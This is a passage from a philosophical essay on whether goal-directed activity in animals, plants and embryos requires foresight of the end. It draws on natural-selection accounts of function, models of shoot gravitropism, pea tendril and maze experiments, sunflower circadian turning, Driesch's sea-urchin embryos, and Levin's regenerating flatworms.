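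Natural selection can explain this without foresight. Among the ancestors of today's wasps, those that stored suitable prey in sound burrows left more surviving young, and the young tended to inherit the behaviour. Over many generations this produced wasps that provide for a larva they will never meet. The larva that will eat this cricket does not exist yet and plays no part in causing the wasp to fetch the cricket. Larvae that fed in the past are part of the cause, because without them there would be no such wasps. So premise 3 is satisfied, with a history of earlier results of the same kind taking the place of the end.

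Behaviour with this sort of history should suit conditions that were common in the past and can go wrong in others. James remarked that fish bite at worms because most worms are not on hooks. Lloyd Morgan (1900), in *Animal Behaviour*, describes a simpler case from the American zoologist H. S. Jennings. *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, swims by beating tiny hairs. When it touches something solid, most of the hairs slow down, and it stays where it is. Many of the animals therefore collect around clumps of bacteria, which they eat, but they also collect around blotting paper and stay there just as long. Lloyd Morgan concluded that a living cell's reactions can serve a biological end without any conscious purpose. Stopping on contact was presumably useful because the things *Paramecium*'s ancestors bumped into were often food.

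Biologists had long been uneasy about describing such cases in terms of ends. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word *teleonomic* for systems directed towards an end, so that biologists could recognise that they were directed without implying that the end itself acts as a cause. He noted that some biologists had been willing to say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. The term makes it acceptable to say that the turtle came ashore to lay its eggs, but it doesn't explain what makes that statement true.

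The philosopher Larry Wright gave an answer in the 1970s. On his account, an animal does something for the sake of a result when two conditions hold:

1. the behaviour tends to bring about that result;
2. the behaviour occurs *because* it tends to bring about that result.

The second condition rules out accidental results. Pulling with the bill tends to return eggs to the nest, and geese pull because pulling has had that effect. A goose may also flatten the grass every time she pulls, but that is not why geese pull. Wright's "because" can cover a thought-out plan or a learned habit as well as natural selection, so his account does not presuppose that acting for an end requires an idea of it.

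The philosopher Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's similar account of functions. A scientist notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak now continues because it releases gas that keeps him unconscious. This seems to satisfy Wright's conditions, yet nobody would say that the leak's function is to knock out the scientist.

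Ruth Millikan's theory, published in 1984, avoids this by requiring a history of copying. Roughly, a trait has a function if it descends from earlier copies, and what those copies did helps to explain why there are later ones. The nervous connections behind a goose's pull are copies of earlier ones that helped to return eggs, whereas the leak is not a copy of earlier leaks that survived by gassing people. Millikan's account also allows for failure, because a trait's function depends on its history and not on its present success. When a goose drags her bill across bare ground, the function of the movement is still to retrieve an egg. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, although most never reach one.

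### Whether the end belongs to the animal

Someone might object that this explains why geese in general retrieve eggs, but not why this goose does. The philosopher Elliott Sober compared natural selection to a room that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but to explain why a particular child can read, we would have to look at how she was taught. Natural selection might likewise explain which geese survive, but not why any one of them behaves as it does.

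However, the comparison leaves out inheritance. The goose inherited her nervous connections from earlier geese, some of which hatched only because a parent had rolled an egg back into the nest, whereas the children did not get their ability to read from earlier children whom the rule had admitted. The past success of egg-rolling therefore partly explains why this goose has a nervous system that makes her roll eggs.

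I think we can't answer another objection by appealing to inheritance, because a selected function isn't the same as the animal's own goal.

The function of a heart is to pump blood, but nobody thinks that a heart is trying to do anything. Function and goal can also differ within a single act. When James's diner takes another helping of mutton, the selected function of his eating is nourishment, but his goal is more of that taste, which he may pursue even after eating more than is good for him. So knowing the function of a wasp's behaviour doesn't tell us what goal she has, or whether she has one at all.

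A defender of selected functions can accept this. Premise 4 is false if an act can happen for the sake of an end when nobody has an idea of that end, and the wasp's storing of food appears to be such an act. Whether she also has a goal of her own depends on her present internal states, such as whether one of them represents the cricket in the burrow and could misrepresent it. Natural selection may have produced states like this too. Millikan thinks that desires are an example, since their function is to help bring about what they represent. If James was right about the hen on her second nest, her sitting has both an inherited function and a goal that she learned from her first brood.

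Sitting on a nest regularly flattens the straw as well as hatching chicks, but of these two results only the chicks explain why there are hens that sit. Someone could still insist that only an animal's own goals count as ends, so that a hen on her first nest is not sitting for the sake of chicks. But that would treat the chicks as merely what happens next, like the flattened straw, despite this difference.

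## Plants that bend, climb and turn before sunrise

Geese and wasps have nervous systems, so someone could still suspect that an idea of the result guides their behaviour. Plants have no nerves, but they do things that look increasingly like foresight: a shoot knocked flat grows upright again, pea tendrils reportedly move differently towards thick and thin poles before touching them, and young sunflowers turn east while it is still dark.

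### A shoot that grows upright

Certain cells in a shoot contain dense grains of starch. When the shoot tips over, the grains sink to what is now the bottom of each cell. *Rapid translocation of NGR proteins driving polarization of PIN-activating D6 protein kinase* describes how proteins that pump out the growth hormone auxin then gather on the lower side of the cell, and auxin builds up along the lower side of the shoot. The cells there lengthen faster than those above, so the shoot bends upwards. *Physiological and transcriptomic assessment of Arabidopsis identifies two distinct gravity signaling systems* reports that mutants without starch still respond to gravity, though less strongly, so the grains are probably not the plant's only way of sensing it.

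This explains why a shoot starts to bend but not why it stops in the right place. In 1879 the German botanist Julius Sachs proposed what Oliveri, Moulton and colleagues (2023), in *Active shape control by plants in dynamic environments*, identify as the first model of the process. In Sachs's model, each point on the stem bends at a rate that depends only on how far it leans from the vertical. Bastien, Bohr and colleagues (2013), in *Unifying model of shoot gravitropism reveals proprioception as a central feature*, compared shoots from eleven species of flowering plant and found that this was not enough. The simplest model that fitted also had each point respond to how curved it already was. For small tilts, their equation is

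dC/dt = −βA − γC

Here A is the tilt of a short segment away from the vertical, and C is its curvature, or how quickly the tilt changes with distance towards the tip. The left-hand side is the rate at which the curvature changes over time. β measures how sensitive the segment is to its tilt, and γ how sensitive it is to its curvature. The first term bends a leaning segment upwards, and the second straightens a bent one.

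Suppose the bendable part of the stem is 10 cm long, β/γ is 0.2 per centimetre, and a clamp holds the base 30 degrees from the vertical. The stem starts straight, so every segment leans by 30 degrees and begins to bend upwards at the same rate. The tip becomes upright first because its direction depends on all the bending below it.

If the segments sensed only tilt, the lower ones would still be leaning when the tip reached the vertical, so they would keep bending and push the tip past it. *Analytical Solution of the Proprio-Graviceptive equation for shoot gravitropism of plants* (Bastien, Moulia and colleagues, 2012) gives the exact solution for this case. With the numbers above, the tip swings about 12 degrees past the vertical, then back to 9 degrees on the original side, and continues in shrinking swings.

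With curvature sensing, a segment that leans by 20 degrees stops bending once it curves by 4 degrees per centimetre, because the two terms cancel (0.2 × 20 = 4). In a segment that is upright but still bent, the gravity term is zero, so the segment starts to straighten. In the full solution, the tip comes to within about 3 degrees of the vertical, settles about 4 degrees from it and never crosses it.

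The outcome depends on what Bastien and colleagues call the bending number, the length of the bending zone multiplied by β/γ. The bending number is 2 in this example. If it were 3, the tip would first overshoot the vertical by less than a degree, then settle closer to it than it does here. Bastien, Douady and Moulia (2014), in *A unifying modeling of plant shoot gravitropism*, report that most of the plants they measured had values between 2 and 5, and some shoots do overshoot for a while.

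Nothing in the equation refers to a later time. Each segment responds to its present tilt and curvature, and the upright shape results from many segments doing this at once. The final angle of 4 degrees is where the two responses balance, not a value stored in the stem, and it would be different if light came from one side. Bastien, Douady and Moulia (2015), in *A Unified Model of Shoot Tropism in Plants*, added light to the model and found that the tip comes to rest at a compromise between the direction of the light and the vertical. A similar model for roots, in *A quantitative model for spatio-temporal dynamics of root gravitropism*, has the same mathematics for small angles as a weight on a spring with friction, and nobody thinks that the weight foresees where it will come to rest.

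Real growth is irregular. Hoffmann and Mahadevan (2026), in *How to grow a straight filament*, studied a rod whose growth varies at random. They found that if each segment responds only to its own condition, the rod must sense its orientation as well as its curvature to stay straight, because a long, gentle bend has hardly any curvature at any one point. Curvature sensing can be enough if signals can travel along the rod. These signals may be delayed, in which case they carry information about how the rod was a little earlier, not how it will be.

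The shoot has both of the usual marks of purpose. It reaches nearly the same posture from many starting positions, and it starts again if someone tips it over a second time. Negative feedback accounts for both. It is less certain that growing upright is also the shoot's selected function. Bastien and colleagues say there is little direct evidence that the response is adaptive, though they offer some indirect evidence. Only the growing part of a stem can bend, so a stem that corrected its wobbles too slowly would be left with permanent kinks. All the species they examined had combinations of length, thickness and bending number that avoid this, which is what we would expect if kinked plants had done worse.

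### Pea tendrils and the pole

A shoot responds to gravity, which is always present, but a tendril has to find something to climb. The tendrils of a pea plant sweep round in loops as they grow. In *Flexible control of movement in plants*, Guerra, Peressotti and colleagues (2019) studied pea plants whose leaves each ended in a pair of tendrils that could open and close. They asked whether the pair opens differently for different poles, as a human hand does for different objects before grasping them.

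Experimenters grew pea plants alone in chambers, each with a wooden pole 12 cm from its first leaf, and photographed them every three minutes until the tendrils began to coil. Some poles were 1.2 cm thick and others 3 cm. With a thin pole, the tendrils reached a typical top speed of 12.1 mm per minute and opened to 45.6 mm. With a thick pole, the figures were 6.7 mm per minute and 37.4 mm. When the experimenters replaced the poles with photographs of them on the chamber wall, thickness made no significant difference, and the plants eventually fell over, as they did with no pole.

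The peas did the reverse of people, who open their hands wider for thicker objects. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a thick pole is harder to hold, and that the plant saves energy for coiling by moving less on the way. This may be right, but it makes their statistics less convincing, because they used one-tailed tests. These look for a difference in only one direction and are fair only if the researchers chose that direction beforehand, and the comparison with hands would have suggested the opposite one. The difference in opening had a *p*-value of 0.044, which would be about 0.09 in a test that allowed for both directions. The figures for the thin pole are also identical in the experiment that compared a pole with no pole and in the one that compared thin with thick. The same plants seem to have been used in both, so if they happened to be unusually vigorous, that would have affected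 both results.

Guerra and colleagues considered three ways a pea could detect the thickness of a pole that its tendrils haven't reached: light-sensitive cells in the leaves, airborne chemicals, and echoes from clicks made by the plant. The photographs count against a response to the pole's appearance alone, but they also differed from real poles in having nothing in the soil. *Kinematic Evidence of Root-to-Shoot Signaling for the Coding of Support Thickness* (Guerra, Bonato and colleagues, 2022) mentions a later experiment in which the pole was raised off the ground. The plants kept circling and then fell over, so the tendrils may depend on something that the roots have detected.

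To test this, researchers gave each of forty pea plants one of four types of pole, two of which had different thicknesses above and below ground. The table shows typical values for each group of ten plants.

| Pole | Minutes until coiling | Top speed (mm per minute) | Widest opening (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thin throughout | 1145 | 14 | 39 |
| Thick throughout | 1638 | 12 | 30 |
| Thin below, thick above | 2592 | 15 | 53 |
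| Thick below, thin above | 2350 | 14 | 43 |

If the roots set the movement, a pole that is thin below should produce the movement for a thin pole, and one that is thick below should produce the movement for a thick pole. The third row partly fits this, because the tendrils moved faster and opened wider than for a pole that was thick throughout. But they also opened wider than for the thin pole. The fourth row doesn't fit, because speed and opening were not significantly different from those for a thin pole. Guerra and colleagues reply that a plant prepared for a difficult thick pole can easily adapt to a thin one. That is possible, but they could also have counted the opposite result as evidence that the roots set the movement.

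With either mixed pole, the plants took roughly twice as long as with a thin pole, and their openings were wide. Perhaps a mismatch disturbs the plant whichever way round it is. The test statistics are also larger than ten plants in each group could produce, so the tests appear to have counted several measurements from one plant as if they came from different plants, which usually makes a difference look more certain than it is. Both studies come from the same group in Padua, so I would want another laboratory to repeat the finding about thickness before relying on it.

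Even if the finding holds up, the phrase "before contact" may mislead, because the plant may be responding to something its roots have already met. *When two become one*, a 2025 pea study, says that roots might detect a support by touching its buried part or through chemicals that the roots themselves release. Guerra, Bruno and colleagues (2024), in *Ascent and Attachment in Pea Plants*, also appeal to past events, suggesting that the movement develops by trial and error as information passes from one leaf to the next.

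Researchers in this field often describe the tendrils in stronger terms. *Can Plants Move Like Animals?* says that climbing plants might represent actions in terms of their perceivable consequences, but concedes that this is "a strong inference". *Plant Behavior*, a 2025 review, says that plants appear to anticipate their movements before they reach a support, and cites Charles and Francis Darwin's observation that climbers reject supports that are too smooth or too large. But a tendril that winds round a glass rod and then unwinds has already touched the rod, so it doesn't need to anticipate anything to reject it.

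The poles of mixed thickness could in principle reveal an internal representation. A plant that opened its tendrils for a thin pole and met a thick one would have made a mistake, and a state that can be mistaken is more than a simple push. But the mistake would be about the pole, which is already there, rather than the end, which is a tendril wrapped round it. In this respect the pea would be like the frog whose spinal cord registers where its limbs are.

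### Turning east in the dark

A sunflower bud faces west at sunset. According to *Sunflower inflorescences absorb maximum light energy if they face east*, it turns during the night, when there is no sun to follow, and faces nearly east well before sunrise.

The stem turns by growing unevenly. *Multiple light signaling pathways control solar tracking in sunflowers* explains that the stem's east side grows more during the day and its west side more at night. The responses to tilt and curvature that bring a fallen shoot upright might also raise a westward-leaning stem, but they would not normally bend it far to the east, so something else must make the west side grow at night.

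Botanists attribute this partly to the plant's *circadian clock*, a roughly daily cycle of chemical activity inside its cells. The cycle continues for a while without any change in the light, and light shifts it earlier or later to keep it in step with the sun. A cell can therefore be in its "late night" state without any outside signal. Because the clock supplies only a time, the plant also needs a cue for which way is east. *East‐facing Helianthus annuus has maximal number and mass of kernel‐filled seeds* attributes the eastward direction to the clock and environmental cues together.

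*Multiple light signaling pathways control solar tracking in sunflowers* reports that young sunflowers can start following the sun on their first day in a field after being moved from a growth chamber. The genes active on that day differ from those active in plants that have been tracking for longer, so something inside the plants changes as tracking becomes established.

A stem that turns east at three in the morning may be directed at the sunrise, or it may only be repeating a rhythm. An unexpected change in the light helps to show which. Suppose a lamp to the east of a plant has come on at six every morning for weeks, and one night it comes on at midnight. If a clock drives the turn, the stem will still be partway round when the lamp comes on. If the lamp kept coming on at midnight, the clock would shift over the following days, and the turn would shift with it.

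The plant's failure on the first night would show that it relies on an internal state that can be out of step with the world. It wouldn't show that the plant lacks anticipation, because a person who got up at five to watch the sunrise would also miss it if it came at midnight. But if she read in the newspaper beforehand that sunrise was moving, she could set her alarm for the new time without ever having seen a midnight sunrise. A clock that only light can shift could adjust only after exposure to the new schedule.

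This resembles the case of Balleine's rats, which had to eat a food while hungry before hunger changed how hard they worked for it. But the rats could combine what they learned about the food with a separate fact about the lever, and nothing in the sunflower's night-time turn suggests that the plant does anything similar.

The late-night state of the plant's clock may be a stored rhythm that is also directed at the next sunrise. It seems to have prospective reference, because earlier sunrises set it, it prepares the plant for the next one, and it can be wrong about when that will be. It would not qualify in Lloyd Morgan's stricter sense, because the plant doesn't place tomorrow on any mental plan of time. It also isn't an idea of the end. The clock tracks when light is due, but we have no reason to think that anything in the stem stands for the benefit of catching it.

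The benefit is not settled, at least for older plants. Once the flower opens, the head stops following the sun and usually stays facing east. *Regional prevailing wind directions cannot explain the global east facing*, a survey from 2025, considers eight explanations for this and finds several inadequate. For example, facing east would spare the flower some heat at midday, but so would facing west. *Sunflower inflorescences absorb maximum light energy if they face east* proposes that heads collect the most light facing east where afternoons are cloudier than mornings. Young plants turn every day, so selection may have favoured turning for a different reason than it favoured old heads staying still. We can recognise that a trait probably has a selected function before we know which effect it was selected for.

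### Words for what plants do

The British botanist Agnes Arber thought that all our words for a plant's striving are borrowed from the mind. She wrote that a leaf has an urge to become a whole shoot, but she did not mean that the leaf wishes for anything. On her view, botanists need such words to describe what is distinctive about growth, even though using them seems to imply that plants have minds.

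This is a good reason to read botanists charitably. When someone writes that a pea "searches" for a support, the word may describe a circling movement that ends when the tendril finds something. But Arber's complaint is less serious for the cases above than for growth in general. "Feedback" describes the shoot and "clock" part of what happens in the sunflower, and neither word implies a mind. Borrowed words do more harm when they replace an explanation. Saying that a tendril "plans" its movement suggests that something inside it represents the grasp beforehand, which the experiments would have to show.

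### Peas in a maze

A plant that learned to use a new signal would be harder to explain by feedback or a clock. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) claimed to have found one. They grew peas in Y-shaped mazes, with a fan and a light at the top of the arms. For three days the breeze always came before the light, from the same arm for some plants and from the opposite arm for others. When each plant had grown to the fork, they turned on the fan alone. They reported that the breeze influenced which arm the trained plants grew into, but had no such effect on untrained ones.

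Placing the fan in the arm opposite the light is a good feature of the design, because a plant that merely grew towards moving air should do so whichever arm the light had come from. A plant that grew away from the fan because light had always come from the other side would be using the breeze as a sign of light to come. The plant could also be wrong, since no light comes during the test.

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample and did not find the effect. The original team replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that his set-up was unsuitable for testing this kind of learning. In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel compared the two set-ups and argued that their differences could not explain his failure to find the effect.

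One failed attempt doesn't prove that peas can't learn. But the claim needs more than one positive result, because researchers have consistently reported this kind of learning only in animals, and finding it in peas would be surprising. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites a review of earlier attempts, mostly from the 1960s. Their results were mixed, and nobody had replicated any of the positive ones. Until somebody replicates a positive result, it is better not to rest any argument about purpose on the maze experiment.

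Even a successful replication would show only that the peas had passed something like the test Pavlov gave his dogs, in which an animal learns that one event signals another. The rats passed a more demanding test, outcome devaluation. To run a comparable test on a pea, an experimenter would have to make light less worth having after the training, without showing the plant any more light at the end of the maze, and see whether it still followed the breeze. If it did, it would have a learned response to moving air, but we would have no evidence that the value of the light was why it grew that way.

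### Whether plants are conscious

The maze result attracted attention partly because some people took learning as a sign of consciousness. In 2019, the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued that plants neither have nor need consciousness. They reasoned that consciousness in animals seems to require a brain of some complexity, and plants have nothing comparable. The philosophers Paco Calvo and Miguel Segundo-Ortin disagree. They think it is a mistake to assume that only nerve cells could support experience. In their view, researchers should treat the question as open and look for evidence in what plants do.

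Each side makes a reasonable objection to the other's argument. We identified conscious brains by starting with our own, so they can't show that every other arrangement lacks feeling. But that doesn't make flexible behaviour in a plant evidence of feeling. A stem that rights itself would move the same way with or without feeling, as would the headless frog. Markel similarly says of the maze that learning doesn't imply felt experience. The critics could therefore accept the original result and still reject the conclusion about consciousness.

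*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a reassessment from September 2026, concludes that the two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how to interpret it. Its examples support this. When something wounds a cress plant, a wave of calcium spreads to distant parts and sets off defences there. The plant also responds differently to the vibrations of a chewing insect than to other vibrations. Biologists largely accept the findings about wounding but disagree about whether to call this kind of signalling cognition or merely elaborate physiology. The conclusion fits other cases less well, because whether peas learned anything in the maze and whether tendrils respond to the thickness of a pole are questions about what happened.

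Even if Calvo and Segundo-Ortin are right, that would do little to support the argument that ends must be foreseen. A plant might have a dim feeling of leaning, as Ward would have expected, and be led to straighten without any idea of standing upright. A conscious idea of the end would explain the movement only if the plant felt something about a position it had not yet reached, and that feeling helped bring the position about. The fallen shoot's present tilt and curvature already account for its movement.

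## Embryos that repair their own development

A fallen shoot only has to bend upright, but an embryo has to build a body that does not exist yet. Some embryos build a complete body even after losing half their cells. The German biologist Hans Driesch discovered this in sea urchins and concluded that physics and chemistry could never explain it. If he was right, whatever directs the embryo toward a complete body is not a mechanism, and it is not obviously an idea either.

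### Half a frog and a whole sea urchin

In the 1880s the anatomist Wilhelm Roux supposed that the nucleus of an egg contains a minute structure corresponding to the body, and that cell division splits this structure up so that each cell ends up with the piece for the part it will form. To test this, he killed one of the first two cells of a frog's egg with a hot needle. The other cell developed into half an embryo, like a whole one cut down the middle.

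Driesch (1908), in *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism*, describes trying to repeat this result with sea urchins. In 1891 he shook two-cell embryos hard enough to kill one cell or separate the two. At first the surviving cell developed as Roux would have predicted, producing a hemisphere of eight cells by the time a normal embryo would have had sixteen. But by that evening, when there were about two hundred cells, the rim of the hemisphere had begun to curve inwards, and by morning a small complete sphere was swimming. Driesch still expected it to grow half a gut, but it became a small, whole larva. He later found that even one of the first four cells could produce a whole larva.

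He also pressed eggs between glass plates, so that the first eight cells lay in a flat sheet instead of two rings of four. This gave most of the nuclei different neighbours from usual. The larvae were still normal, whereas they should have had body parts in the wrong places if cell division had given each nucleus a different part of a body plan.

The frog turned out to be more like the sea urchin than it had seemed. The American zoologist T. H. Morgan killed one of the first two cells, as Roux had done. The surviving cell formed half an embryo if he left it undisturbed, but could form a whole one if he turned it over. Driesch thought turning the egg allowed its contents to rearrange themselves.

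In some other animals, such as comb jellies and molluscs, part of an egg usually develops into only part of a body. Driesch suggested that much of this variation between species came from how fluid the egg's contents are. The suggestion is sensible, but it is awkward for his later view that something beyond physics directs an embryo towards its complete form. It would be strange for the success of such a thing to depend on the fluidity of the egg.

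### Why Driesch ruled out a machine

Driesch used "machine" for any definite arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a definite result. His argument that no machine could direct development went roughly as follows:

1. A machine that builds a three-dimensional body must have its own parts arranged in three dimensions.
2. Any large enough piece of a young embryo can form a whole body.
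3. Each such piece must therefore contain the complete machine.
4. The pieces can overlap in any way and differ in size, so every bit of the embryo would have to serve as every part of the machine, which is absurd.

Driesch had already argued that neither outside influences nor the breakdown of a complicated chemical could explain why each organ forms where it does. He concluded that life involves a further factor, which he called *entelechy*. He took the word from Aristotle and explained it as something that "bears the end in itself".

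Entelechy first appears in his work as the letter E in a formula:

fate of a part = f(s, l, E)

Here s is the size of the embryo or fragment, l is the position of the part within it, and E is a constant that includes the normal proportions of the species. Driesch said the formula could predict where an organ would form if we know E. But we learn those proportions by looking at normal animals. The formula predicts that a fragment will develop towards the normal form, and calling E entelechy doesn't explain how.

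Driesch did not introduce entelechy as a conscious plan. He compared the cells that build a larva's skeleton to workmen building a bridge, who can take over each other's jobs if some fall ill, but he warned that the cells have no experience and have learned nothing. In his lectures the following year, he called the similar factor that directs an animal's actions a "psychoid", because he thought it was not a mind but could be described only by analogy with one. Entelechy therefore resembles von Hartmann's unconscious idea, and again the only evidence for it is the results it was meant to explain.

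The argument against machines needs a separate answer, since it might succeed even if entelechy is a poor replacement. Its second premise is a little too strong. The first two divisions of a sea-urchin egg run from top to bottom, so each of the first four cells gets some material from both ends. The third division separates the upper cells from the lower ones, and Driesch admitted that larvae grown from single cells of the eight-cell stage would have some defects. He also admitted that when *Tubularia*, a relative of the jellyfish, regrows its head on a shortened stem, the new head isn't strictly in proportion, although he assumed that it was in order to keep the theory simple. The problem remains despite these corrections, because he still grew whole larvae from half and quarter embryos.

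The more serious mistake is in the third premise. A piece that can form a whole body doesn't have to contain the complete arrangement already, if its parts can make a new one after the cut. Driesch's own explanation of how a fragment recovers its front and back is a good example. He suggested that every tiny part of the egg has a direction, like a magnet. When a bar magnet breaks, each piece has two poles, although there were no poles at the break before.

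We also now know that nearly every cell of an embryo has a full set of genes, so a fragment still has them all. In that respect every part of the embryo is the same, and Driesch thought no machine could be the same in every part. But shared genes can't fully explain the repair, because cells with the same genes still have to become different tissues in the right places.

### A gradient that fits a smaller embryo

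Driesch considered whether a signal might start at one end of a fragment and weaken on its way inwards. In a footnote he gave two objections. A signal that varied only in strength could hardly produce many distinct structures. And signals from the two ends would produce structures of the normal size, so a short fragment would have normal-sized ends and no middle.

The biologist Lewis Wolpert answered the first objection in 1969. He proposed that cells respond to thresholds in a chemical's concentration, so that one tissue forms where the concentration is high, another where it is lower, and a third where the chemical is nearly absent. One smooth gradient can therefore produce three stripes with sharp edges. Later signals can divide each stripe further.

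The second objection is better. Suppose that a chemical enters an embryo at one end and breaks down as it spreads. Its concentration at a distance x from that end is roughly

C(x) = C₀e^(−x/λ)

C₀ is the concentration at the source, and λ is the distance over which the concentration falls to about 37 per cent of C₀. If λ is 50 micrometres and cells form the first tissue wherever the concentration is above half of C₀, the tissue will be about 35 micrometres long. That is about a third of the length of a 100-micrometre embryo, but more than two thirds of a 50-micrometre fragment, which leaves too little room for everything else, as Driesch said.

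The proportions are right again if λ shrinks with the embryo. With λ at 25 micrometres, the first tissue takes up about 17 of the 50 micrometres, or a third. So Driesch's objection works only if the signal's range stays the same.

A frog embryo that loses its belly side can develop into a small, well-proportioned tadpole. In 2013 Hidehiko Inomata and colleagues described how frog embryos adjust the range of a protein called Chordin. Chordin spreads from the back of the embryo towards the belly, and enzymes break it down on the way. Another protein, Sizzled, comes from the belly side and blocks those enzymes, so more Sizzled lets Chordin spread further. But Chordin also reduces the production of Sizzled. In a small embryo, less Sizzled builds up, so the enzymes break down more Chordin and its range shrinks.

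This is negative feedback, which adjusts the pattern to the size of the embryo although neither protein represents the tadpole or even the embryo's length. It doesn't explain the whole body, and the frog's proteins may not work the same way in a sea urchin. But Driesch had claimed that *no* physical arrangement could produce the right proportions in a fragment, and a single arrangement that can do so is enough to refute that claim.

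He had another argument, which gradients don't answer as directly. The bones of a foot are all made of much the same material but have different shapes, so he thought that chemical differences could not explain their shapes. This overlooks that cells can respond to chemicals by growing faster in one place than in another, or by moving towards a signal. For example, the wandering cells that build the skeleton of a sea-urchin larva respond to a growth factor that comes from particular parts of the embryo's outer layer. They can end up in the right places without any of them having a plan of the skeleton, just as workmen can follow marks on the ground without having seen a drawing of the bridge.

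### When growth stops

The marine biologist E. S. Russell thought that it was a mistake to choose between machines and minds. Russell (2018), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, an abridged chapter from a book of 1945, lists five marks that goal-directed activity usually has, whether it occurs in behaviour, in bodily processes or in growth:

1. The activity stops when it reaches the goal.
2. If it does not reach the goal, it usually continues.
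3. It may vary, either by trying another method or by using one method more when another falls short.
4. It can reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings, and the result is more constant than the route.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

A newt that loses a leg grows a new one, and the regrowth stops when the leg is complete. Such activity also stops if someone else supplies the result. A rabbit that has lost blood makes more red cells, and a rabbit with too much blood destroys the extra cells. But if an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly replaces the blood, the rabbit does neither.

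Russell reported a similar finding about wounds from the surgeon Alexis Carrel. A wound closes partly because the tissue beneath it contracts and partly because skin cells grow over it. According to Carrel, if something prevents one of these, the other speeds up and the wound closes in the same amount of time. He concluded that the course of healing depends on the end to be attained.

These are good reasons to think that the end helps explain the activity, but they don't show that anything represents the end. The kidneys respond to a shortage of oxygen in the blood by releasing a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce more red cells. A transfusion that makes up the shortage removes the stimulus for extra production. In the same way, both kinds of healing might respond to how much of the wound is still open. If contraction fails, the wound stays larger, and this could make the skin cells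 grow faster.

Negative feedback could therefore produce the first four marks. We can't observe the fifth in the same way. When Morgan turned a frog's egg over, he may have removed a limit on its development or supplied one of the conditions that determined it, and the embryo looks the same either way.

Russell believed that neither mechanism nor human purpose could explain this directedness, which he considered basic to life. He said that organisms strive to complete themselves, but usually not consciously and seldom with foresight of the end. He regarded conscious purpose as a special development of something much older. Unlike Ward, he attributed only striving, not feeling, to all living things. His marks are useful even to someone who rejects his view of mechanism, because an experimenter can look for most of them without first deciding what an embryo feels.

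The zoologist W. E. Agar went further than Russell and attributed goals to single cells. *Agar, Embryology and Evolution* (2005) summarizes his 1943 book, in which he thought that cells have experiences, which may not be conscious, and seek satisfaction and avoid dissatisfaction. When an experimenter separates the cells of an amphibian embryo, they move about until they form a smooth ball. Agar took this to be a kind of trial and error that ended when each cell had satisfactory contact with others.

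But he denied that the cells anticipate the finished organ. He wrote that the cells that build an eye can't have "its preparation as an organ of sight" among their goals. He compared them to a wasp that builds a nest because building is satisfying, much as James had said of the hen on her eggs. Natural selection explains why cells with such limited goals make an eye that works.

Agar was right to separate what a cell responds to from what its activity eventually produces, but his claim that the cell feels satisfaction is harder to accept. In the 1960s the biologist Malcolm Steinberg argued that mixed embryonic cells sort themselves into layers largely because some kinds stick together more strongly than others, much as oil separates from water. If this explains the smooth ball, then the ball is no evidence that the cells enjoy touching. Agar's distinction doesn't depend on the cells feeling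 anything. A cell can stop moving when it has enough contact with its neighbours, and this can help form an eye, even if nothing in the embryo represents an eye.

### Tadpoles with misplaced faces

In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin studied frog embryos that, unlike Driesch's, had all their parts but had some of them in the wrong places. They caused facial defects early in development, then at each later stage compared the shapes and relative positions of the tadpoles' facial structures with those of normal tadpoles.

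Over the first few months, misshapen jaws and gill arches became more normal in both shape and position. The misplaced structures moved in significantly different ways from normal ones, both from front to back and from side to side. Facial structures also move during normal growth, but their usual movements should have left a misplaced jaw in the wrong place.

This is plasticity, and it rules out a fixed sequence of movements. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin suggested that each structure measures its position relative to nearby organs and adjusts it. That would be feedback again, with a normal distance as the set value. A tadpole could correct its face this way without representing a whole face, because each part would need only to respond to its neighbours. However, the study didn't identify the measuring mechanism, so it doesn't rule out a more complete representation.

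### Flatworms that grow a second head

Flatworms provide better evidence that a body can store information about what it will build. If someone cuts the head and tail off a planarian, a small freshwater flatworm, the middle piece normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues reported briefly soaking such pieces in octanol, which blocks the channels that carry electrical signals between neighbouring cells. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end, and the rest looked normal.

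When the researchers later cut the normal-looking worms again, this time in plain water, about the same proportion grew two heads. Before this cut, the worms' tissues and the activity of several important genes had seemed ordinary, but the pattern of voltage across their cells was different. When the researchers altered the voltage, the worms went back to growing one head.

Disturbed growth in the tadpoles returned towards the normal form, but in the flatworms the form that regrew was different, although nobody had altered the genes. The flatworm result counts against the view, held by both Aristotle and Driesch, that a species has a single fixed form that growth always tends towards.

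Levin regards the voltage pattern as a memory of the body to be built. Like an internal representation of an end, the pattern exists before the new head does, affects what grows, and need not match the worm's present anatomy. But if it stood for a two-headed body, we would expect these worms to grow two heads regularly, and most of them did not. The results fit a switch that can settle either way at least as well. A switch can affect what grows without representing it, just as railway points direct a train without representing the station. It is also unclear what would make the pattern mistaken. A system whose selected function is to make one head may be failing when it makes two, but it can fail in this way without misrepresenting anything.

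### Whether to call cells intelligent

Levin thinks biologists should use words such as "goal", "agent" and "intelligence" for developing tissues. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) follow James in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. They define an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and say a system has a goal whenever the methods of fields such as control theory and behavioural science are good at predicting and controlling it. They say intelligence comes in degrees and an agent need not be conscious. For example, a human embryo has the goal of forming a child, even if it dies before birth.

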